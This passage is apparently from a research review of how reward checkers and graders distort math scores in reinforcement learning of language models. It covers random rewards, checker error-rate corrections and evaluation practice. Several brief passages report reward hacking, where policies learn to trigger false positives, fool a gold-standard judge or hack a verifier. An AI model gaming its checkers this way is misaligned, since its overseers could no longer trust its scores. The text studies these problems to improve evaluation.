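Mao and colleagues conclude that the gain depends on the model being trained as well as on the rollouts. The pretraining checkpoint's rollouts provide very little evidence for this, because the single run that reached 80.0% accounts for 4.2 of the 4.5 points. The other 15 runs gained only about 0.4 points on average. The evidence is stronger with the mid-training checkpoint's rollouts, where the best run accounts for 2.7 of the 13.7 points. Both checkpoints gained more from those rollouts, so Chen and colleagues may be right that rollout quality matters too.

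The differences between runs also point to chance. Even when the average push is zero, an individual run can drift. A model that starts at 13.5% can lose at most 13.5 points but can gain up to 86.5, so random movement could raise the average score. Chance explains Shao and colleagues' result less well, because their model started near 50% and improved consistently across runs with clipping.

When each model wrote its own rollouts, random rewards added 26.8 points on average to the mid-training checkpoint, and four of eight runs reached 59.0% to 77.5%. Picking out the best runs requires grading the test, so their scores don't show what a developer could achieve without correct answers. Over 12 mid-training checkpoints, the average change ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points at only three. For the pretraining checkpoint, random rewards added 4.3 points on average, compared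 with 79.5 for correct rewards.

### Whether the model recalls memorized answers

Qwen2.5-Math-7B can complete many MATH-500 problems from partial text, so random rewards may simply make it recall their solutions more often. The much smaller gains on AIME 2025 fit this explanation.

Wu and colleagues trained on newly generated arithmetic problems from RandomCalculation and compared correct rewards with three alternatives. The first gave rewards at random with 50% probability, the second rewarded every wrong answer and no correct one, and the third rewarded the model's most common wrong answer. Only correct rewards gave stable gains.

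This shows that random rewards don't improve mathematical ability in general, but leaves open whether recall caused the gains on MATH-500. Writing Python without running it may help little with long calculations. If so, the clipping explanation also predicts no gain on these problems. The partial credit for close answers also made the correct rewards more informative than usual.

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looked for signs of recall inside the model. After training with spurious rewards, the answers became more predictable to the model and the questions less so, which the paper interprets as a switch from reasoning to memory. But it classifies a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. A question would therefore count as leaked even if the model got it right because it wrote code or put its answer in a box.

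Some results are hard to explain as memorized answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed accurate when Shao and colleagues changed the numbers in familiar problems, but it stopped writing code when they rewrote the same problems with a different story. The model may have memorized a way of solving familiar types of problem, in which case the explanations based on contamination and habit partly overlap.

Mao and colleagues also trained a mid-training checkpoint on prompts in which random tokens replaced the question. When the prompts kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, show the reasoning and give the answer on a final line, the best of 32 runs raised accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy always stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The prompts contained no problems, so the policy can't have gained by recalling answers to them. It more likely got better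 at writing out its working or finishing with an answer in the right form.

### Whether the model learns the answer format

Before training, the checker could find an answer in only 78.9% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 solutions. The model scored 49.4%, so about 62.6% of the answers the checker found were right. If training had let the checker find an answer in every solution without changing that accuracy, the score would have risen by 13.2 points. This is close to the 13.8-point gain from the format reward but well below the 21.4-point gain from random rewards.

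Changes to the prompt also show that format is only part of the explanation. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a post about the same project, describes a prompt of meaningless placeholder text that raised the model's score by 19.4 points, to 68.8%, without any training. With that prompt, the checker could find an answer in 84.1% of solutions, and about 82% of those answers were right, so most of the gain came from more accurate answers rather than more readable ones. With another prompt, the checker could find an answer in more of the solutions (93.1%), but the score was lower (61.6%).

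These results suggest that the untrained model's score understates its ability. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a training method said to improve reasoning should at least beat a prompt with a few worked examples, which requires no training.

### Telling the explanations apart

All the explanations assume that the untrained model can already do more than its score shows. Some of them could also be true together, because clipping and chance concern why the policy changes, while code, memorized answers and format concern what the model does more often as a result. For instance, clipping could make the model put its answers in a box more often.

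Some experiments could separate these explanations. Researchers could isolate the effect of clipping by comparing average rather than best scores across many runs with and without it, using the same number of updates. If the gain comes from memorized answers, it should disappear on new problems of the same type and difficulty. If it comes from format, it should disappear when people grade both the trained and untrained models' answers regardless of format. Mao and colleagues also suggest measuring pass@k, which would help show whether random rewards let a model solve problems it couldn't solve before or only make it more reliable on those it could.

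### Consequences for experiments on checkers

Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards produced about 74% of the gain on MATH-500 that correct rewards produced. Only the remaining 7.7 percentage points depended on whether the checker's verdicts were right, so a poor checker could look almost as good as a perfect one.

The effect may already have influenced published comparisons. Cai and colleagues used a language-model verifier, whose J was probably close to zero, as the only reward. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score rose, while Llama-3.2-3B's fell. From the Qwen result alone, a reader might have concluded that training with even a weak verifier improves a model's mathematics somewhat.

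*Spurious Rewards* therefore recommends testing several model families and including random or similar rewards as controls. If a checker raises a score by 25 points and random rewards raise it by 21, at most four points of the gain are evidence that the checker's verdicts helped. A format reward is also a useful control because it shows how much a model can gain just from presenting its answers properly. Each random control needs several runs because Mao and colleagues' results varied widely.

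Nearly all the training studies that Gupta and Joshi surveyed used a Qwen model, and some, but not all, Qwen models improve when trained with random rewards. Comparing two checkers on the same model is still fair. But if that model improves regardless of the checker's verdicts, the comparison will probably understate how much a better checker would help another model.

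## Reporting results with the checker used in training

Researchers often grade a trained model with the same kind of checker that rewarded it. The model adapts to that checker during training, so a higher test score may reflect better mathematics, answers that the checker parses more easily, or wrong answers that the checker accepts.

### From true accuracy to the score

Let $p$ be the share of a model's answers that are correct and $m$ the share that the checker accepts. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct answers accepted, or 1 − FNR. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard relationship, which in this notation is

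$$m = p \times \text{TPR} + (1 - p) \times \text{FPR}$$

The first term counts the correct answers that the checker accepts, and the second counts the wrong ones.

Suppose that 60% of a model's answers are correct, and the checker accepts 80% of correct answers and no wrong ones. The score is 0.6 × 0.8, or 48%. Training with this checker rewards only answers in forms it can parse, so the model learns to use those forms. If the checker then accepts 98% of the model's correct answers, the score rises by 10.8 points to 58.8%, even though the model still gets only 60% of answers right.

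The same starting score can change for other reasons. In the table, the checker's false-positive rate is 0% before training in every row.

| What training changes | True accuracy | TPR | FPR afterwards | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the form of answers | 60% → 60% | 80% → 98% | 0% | 48% → 58.8% |
| Only the mathematics | 60% → 70% | 80% → 80% | 0% | 48% → 56% |
| The mathematics, but with more answers in forms the checker rejects | 60% → 70% | 80% → 70% | 0% | 48% → 49% |
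| The policy learns to trigger false positives | 60% → 50% | 80% → 80% | 30% | 48% → 55% |

In the second row, the checker's errors make the measured gain smaller than the true gain. If both error rates stay the same, the false-positive rate cancels when one score is subtracted from the other, and the measured gain is J times the true gain, here 0.8 × 10 = 8 points. The checker therefore ranks two models in the right order if its error rates are the same for both. Comparing two models trained with the same checker is safer than comparing either with the untrained model, because both trained models have probably learned the format the checker accepts.

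The case in the third row can occur when a developer trains with a tolerant checker and reports results with a strict one. Huang and colleagues were concerned about this for their hybrid checkers, since a policy rewarded for answers that only a language model recognizes as correct may lose points on a test graded by rules.

The fourth row looks almost the same as the second, although accuracy fell by ten points. A separate grader will reveal the drop unless it makes the same mistakes as the training checker. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which policies trained with reasoning judges also fooled the gold-standard judge, and won 89.6% of comparisons on a creative-writing test.

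### Correcting a score for checker errors

Solving the formula for $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{m - \text{FPR}}{J}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common something is when the test for it is imperfect. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to scores from language-model judges. It estimates the judges' error rates from a calibration set, a sample of answers whose correct verdicts are known.

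In the first example, the correction gives 0.48/0.8 before training and 0.588/0.98 afterwards, both 60%. But a developer who measured the error rates only before training would compute 0.588/0.8, or 73.5%, for the trained model. The correction would then increase the false gain from 10.8 points to 13.5. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the same calibration can be used for several models only if the judge errs equally often on each. That is unlikely to hold for a model before and after training with that judge.

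The formula also magnifies errors in the score when J is small. An error of one point changes the estimate by two points if J is 0.5 and by 20 points if J is 0.05. The language-model verifier that Cai and colleagues tested on MATH-500 had a J near zero, so its scores would provide almost no information about accuracy, with or without correction.

Small calibration sets add uncertainty. Suppose that a checker never accepts wrong answers, a model scores 54% with it, and the checker accepts 90 of 100 answers known to be correct. The model's estimated accuracy is then 54% / 0.9 = 60%. But the checker's true acceptance rate for correct answers could plausibly be between 84% and 96%, which would put the model's accuracy between 56% and 64%. That range is wider than many of the gains that studies of checkers report.

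If the score is below the false-positive rate, the formula gives a negative accuracy. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a model to judge whether pairs of items from different reviews were similar, and set the corrected estimate to zero whenever the measured rate was below the false-positive rate. The model wrongly matched 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs, a false-positive rate of 3.2%, but with so few pairs the true rate could be as low as about 1% or as high as about 9%. The confidence intervals included this uncertainty, but the researchers still had to assume that the error rates were the same across all 65,704 pairs.

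A method called PPI++ avoids dividing by J. According to *Bias and Uncertainty*, its estimate in this setting is

$$\hat{p} = \bar{y} + \lambda\,(m_{\text{test}} - m_{\text{cal}})$$

where $\bar{y}$ is the share of correct answers in the calibration set according to people, $m_{\text{cal}}$ is the checker's score on that set, and $m_{\text{test}}$ is its score on the full test. The factor $\lambda$ controls how much the checker's scores count, and researchers choose it to reduce the variance. Suppose people find 62% of a sample correct while the checker accepts 50% of the sample and 48% of the full test. With $\lambda$ at 1, the estimate is 62 + (48 − 50), or 60%. The calibration answers must come from the model being tested, so this method needs new human verdicts for every model.

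### Different scores from identical outputs

In *Answer Format Sensitivity in Qwen3 Math Reasoning Evaluation*, Sang, Xu and colleagues prompted Qwen3 models to end with a line containing "Answer:" and searched for that line. They first noticed a problem when their MATH-500 scores were between 20 and more than 40 points below those in Qwen3's technical report.

Zhou (2026), in *Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation*, graded the same outputs with three scorers. The first looks for the "Answer:" line in the last 300 characters and compares the cleaned-up text with the reference. The second does the same but falls back on a boxed answer if it doesn't find that line. The third is Math-Verify. Of 4,000 solutions by Qwen3-8B, eight for each MATH-500 problem, the three scorers marked 18.55%, 78.15% and 96.35% correct, respectively.

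The 59.6-point difference between the first two scores comes from how the checker finds the answer in the response. Qwen3's developers had trained it to box its answers, and it often did so even when the prompt asked for a different format. The other 18.2 points come from comparing answers mathematically, which accepts 0.5 for 1/2 and $2\sqrt{2}$ for $\sqrt{8}$. On AIME 2024, where every answer is an integer, mathematical comparison added only 2.5 points.

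Math-Verify's score isn't necessarily the true accuracy. In one of Zhou's examples, it accepts $x^2 - 2x + 1$ when the reference answer is $(x-1)^2$, but the expanded form would be wrong if the problem asked for a factorization. Errors of this kind can't explain much of a 78-point range, though.

Zhou also scored the models after training them with CRISP, a method that makes solutions shorter. CRISP gives a copy of the model an instruction to be concise, then trains the model to imitate that copy without being given the instruction itself. It doesn't use a checker's verdicts as rewards. Qwen3-8B's solutions shrank from about 4,900 tokens to 2,050, and their format changed.

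| Model | Scorer | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | "Answer:" line, text comparison | 18.55% | 84.97% | +66.42 |
| Qwen3-8B | With fallback to boxes | 78.15% | 85.70% | +7.55 |
| Qwen3-8B | Math-Verify | 96.35% | 93.00% | −3.35 |
| Qwen3-14B | "Answer:" line, text comparison | 35.05% | 84.17% | +49.12 |
| Qwen3-14B | With fallback to boxes | 71.73% | 84.55% | +12.82 |
| Qwen3-14B | Math-Verify | 94.53% | 91.00% | −3.53 |

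Zhou recommends using one scorer for every row of a comparison. This prevents a researcher from comparing the second scorer's 78.15% with Math-Verify's 93.00% and reporting a gain of almost 15 points. But each change in the table comes from a single scorer, and the changes still range from a gain of 66 points to a loss of three. Using one scorer is necessary but not sufficient, because its error rates can change when the model's output format changes.

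Even the loss was mostly an error of this kind. After training, many solutions had an "Answer:" line and no box, and Math-Verify couldn't parse some of those lines, such as ones that ended in a word. Zhou added a second pass that puts the text from the "Answer:" line in a box and grades it again. This recovered 129 of the 4,000 solutions for the trained Qwen3-8B and 219 for Qwen3-14B, but added at most 0.73 points to the scores from before training. With the second pass, the smaller model loses less than one point after training and the larger gains one to two. However, this scorer accepts a solution if either pass succeeds, so a solution with one answer in the box and another on the last line has two chances to be marked correct.

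Changing the checker can also change how models rank. When Hugging Face regraded the 3,751 models on its public ranking with Math-Verify, they got credit for an average of 61 more of the 1,324 problems. Qwen models' scores more than doubled. DeepSeek models' scores nearly tripled, mainly because the old checker couldn't extract answers from the boxes these models put around them. On two algebra subsets, some models gained almost 90 points. The order of the top 20 models in mathematics changed completely, and many models rose 200 places or more in the overall ranking, which also included other subjects. Rankings shifted because the old checker had rejected a larger share of some models' correct answers than of others'.

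### When a language model regrades the test

Huang and colleagues graded their trained models twice, with rules and with GPT-4o. On most tests the two agreed closely. On Minerva Math, which has 272 problems, they differed by 13.3 points for the untrained Qwen2.5-7B. These scores are from the first version of the study:

| Reward used in training | Minerva score by rules | Minerva score by GPT-4o |
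|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 25.7% | 39.0% |
| Math-Verify | 37.5% | 53.3% |
| Math-Verify with untrained verifier | 41.2% | 50.0% |

The model trained with the hybrid checker got ten more problems right than the model trained with Math-Verify alone when the rules graded the answers, but nine fewer when GPT-4o did. If GPT-4o's grades were right, the rules understated the gain from training with Math-Verify (11.8 points instead of 14.3) and overstated the gain from training with the hybrid (15.5 instead of 11.0). Averaged over all six tests, the hybrid-trained model still led under GPT-4o's grading, but by 2.0 points instead of 3.2.

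If the rules accepted no wrong answers, they recognized about 70% of the correct answers from the model trained with rules and about 82% of those from the model trained with the hybrid. If training with rules had taught the model to write answers that rules accept, the first figure should be higher than the second. A difference of nine or ten problems could be due to chance or to errors by GPT-4o. GPT-4o agreed closely with people on answers to training problems, but it may agree less on Minerva, which has many physics problems with units and rounding. Having people grade a sample of the disputed Minerva answers would show which ranking to believe.

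### Disputed starting scores

A reported gain also depends on how well the researchers measured the untrained model. In 2025, Chandak and colleagues examined seven widely discussed papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*, and argued that the papers' scores for the untrained models were too low compared with Qwen's official scores or other researchers' standardized evaluations. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the untrained model had in those other evaluations. They suggested that unsuitable prompts, poor answer extraction, sampling settings and short token limits lowered the starting scores. If so, reinforcement learning may have mostly taught the models to cope with the test's format.

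Shao and colleagues reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training, compared with 64.3% in a standardized evaluation. Their trained models scored 70.8% with random rewards and 78.5% with correct ones, gains of 21.4 and 29.1 points over the reported starting score. Measured from 64.3%, the gains would be 6.5 and 14.2 points.

This subtraction mixes two scorers, which Zhou warns against. A better evaluation might also have raised the trained models' scores, leaving the gain unchanged, but results from other models suggest that it wouldn't have raised them much. In the evaluation that gave the untrained model 64.3%, three models that other teams had trained from it by reinforcement learning scored between 76.5% and 79.4%, close to the 78.5% that Shao and colleagues reported under their own setup. The runs used different data and methods, so this isn't proof, but it is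 consistent with Shao and colleagues' setup mainly understating the untrained model's score.

*Spurious Rewards* reports that its results hold across several prompts. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, by the same team, notes that the untrained model's score changes a great deal with the prompt, and that meaningless placeholder text works better than the prompts used in standard evaluations. The 64.3% is therefore not the model's true starting point either. The post links to the trained models, so other researchers can grade them and the untrained model under the same conditions.

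Despite the dispute, Shao and colleagues presented the paper at ICML 2026 with the same headline gains. In *Mirage or Method?* (ICLR 2026), Wu, Wang and colleagues revisited this and other surprising claims about reinforcement learning, including that a single training example can be enough. They relate the conflicting conclusions to how well a model already matches the task.

Format can also inflate gains from supervised fine-tuning. *The Emperor's New Reasoning* (2025) found that most of the improvement in its experiments came from matching the expected format, not from better reasoning.

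### Small tests and too few runs

Chandak and colleagues relied on standardized scores from *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025). The two critiques aren't independent, because Ameya Prabhu is an author of both. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine models 20 times each, changing only the random seed, which determines which tokens a model samples. Scores on AIME 2024 varied by up to 15 points.

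They describe the variation as a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points, but the upper end can't be right. If a model answers 30 problems independently, the standard deviation of its score is at most 9.1 points, and their own results for AIME 2024 mostly show 3 to 7. The 15 points are probably the difference between the best and worst runs. Even a standard deviation of 3 to 7 points makes a single run an unreliable measurement.

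Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs on small tests. If single runs have a standard deviation of five points, the average of ten has a standard deviation of about 1.6. The difference between two such averages has a margin of error of about 4.4 points, so ten runs are still too few to confirm a two-point gain on AIME. More runs reduce this error but don't make the 30 problems more representative of mathematics.

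Other settings also affect scores. Changing the sampling temperature moved them by up to 15 points. When Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the same model on five computer clusters, its average AIME 2024 scores differed by up to eight points. Chance alone would usually separate the best and worst of five such averages by about four points, so hardware probably accounts for only part of the difference. One model scored 22.2% under one evaluation framework and 17.7% under another, while a second model scored the same under both.

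Choosing the best checkpoint from a training run also inflates the reported score. If ten checkpoints are equally good and each score has a standard deviation of five points, the highest score will be 7.7 points too high on average. Averaging 32 samples per problem, as Huang and colleagues did for AIME, reduces this error to about 1.4 points.

Hochlehnert and colleagues used a standardized setup to retest models that other teams had trained with reinforcement learning. Most of those based on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B showed no significant gain, including Open-RS, whose developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points. DeepScaleR's model was an exception, rising from 28.7% to 37.0% on AIME 2024 and from 22.3% to 30.3% on AIME 2025.

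The paper's results only partly support its summary, which calls the improvements from reinforcement learning modest. Models trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 12 to 15 points on MATH-500, and one trained from the 1.5-billion-parameter version gained almost 22. Under careful evaluation, many reported gains disappeared for models that were already good at reasoning from other training, but large gains remained for models without such training.

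Better formatting may still account for part of these larger gains. Hochlehnert and colleagues gave every model a suitable prompt and used a tolerant symbolic checker, which should reduce the effect of formatting, but they didn't measure the checker's error rates for each model.

### A defensible procedure

Results should be reported with a grader separate from the training checker, because training changes the policy in ways that raise the training checker's score. Gupta and Joshi's reporting protocol includes a separate description of the evaluation grader, but it doesn't require a different grader. The experiments support using a different one, particularly the run in which a policy hacked Huang and colleagues' verifier. A second language model may share the first one's errors, so people should check some of its verdicts.

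Balunovic and colleagues grade each MathArena answer with two graders that have different weaknesses, a rule-based parser and a language model, Gemini-2.5-Flash. A person reviews the cases where the two disagree, along with parsing errors, suspiciously short outputs that a token limit may have cut off, and solutions that contain the right answer outside the text the parser extracted. People therefore review only a small share of answers, but this process misses any answer that both graders misjudge in the same way.

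Researchers should then use the same grader and settings for every model in a comparison, including the untrained one, as Zhou recommends. If they repair the grader after seeing a new model's failures, they need to regrade the older outputs too, or only the new model will benefit. Hochlehnert and colleagues would allow one difference in settings. They recommend choosing the best sampling temperature for each model and keeping it fixed across tests. Researchers should choose that temperature using problems outside the test.

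Others need more than the checker's name to reproduce a score. In Xin's audit, two configurations of Math-Verify gave different verdicts on about half of the rewritten answers, and the four checkers ranged from accepting none of the answers in scientific notation to accepting all of them. Xin recommends reporting the checker's version, extraction settings and runtime, and how often it returned a verdict. Gupta and Joshi's protocol includes most of these, and Zhou adds the prompt.

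Gupta and Joshi also ask for both error rates, or J with an interval, measured on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training. A sample of accepted answers and a sample of rejected ones, both graded by people, are enough for this. If $a$ is the share of accepted answers that are correct and $b$ is the share of rejected answers that are correct, then

$$p = m\,a + (1 - m)\,b$$

In the first example, 12 of every 52 rejected answers were correct before training, so $b$ was 23.1% and $p$ was 0.48 + 0.52 × 0.231, or 60%. After training, $b$ was 2.9% and $p$ was still 60%. The formula doesn't divide by J, so the estimate stays stable even with a poor checker. If people grade 100 rejected answers before training, the margin of error for $p$ is about four points, and grading 400 halves it. The same samples also give the checker's error rates. For instance, the true-positive rate is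 $ma/p$, which before training was 0.48/0.6, or 80%.

The evidence supports Hochlehnert and colleagues' minimum of ten evaluation runs on tests as small as AIME. These runs measure only the variation from sampling answers from one trained model. Training results can also vary, as they did when Li, Wu and Liu repeated runs with the same judge and data, so claims about a training method also need several training runs. Gupta and Joshi ask for seeds or a measure of variance, and for the final checkpoint's score as well as the best one's.

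They also recommend using more than one model family, with random and format rewards as baselines, because some Qwen models improve even when the reward ignores correctness. Results should include tests newer than the model, since it may have memorized older ones. Hochlehnert and colleagues report overfitting in three models trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, whose scores rose by 2 to 10 points on AIME 2024 but changed by between −0.9 and +2.0 points on AIME 2025. However, Qwen2.5-Math-7B itself scored much lower on AIME 2025 (8.7%) than on AIME 2024 (20.7%), so one might expect a smaller gain there even without overfitting.

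Finally, researchers should publish the model's full outputs with the scores. Chandak et al. and Hochlehnert et al. both ask for this, while Gupta and Joshi ask for the verdicts and code. Zhou could separate extraction errors from comparison errors because the solutions were still available. From a published score of 18.55% alone, nobody could have told that most of the answers were right.
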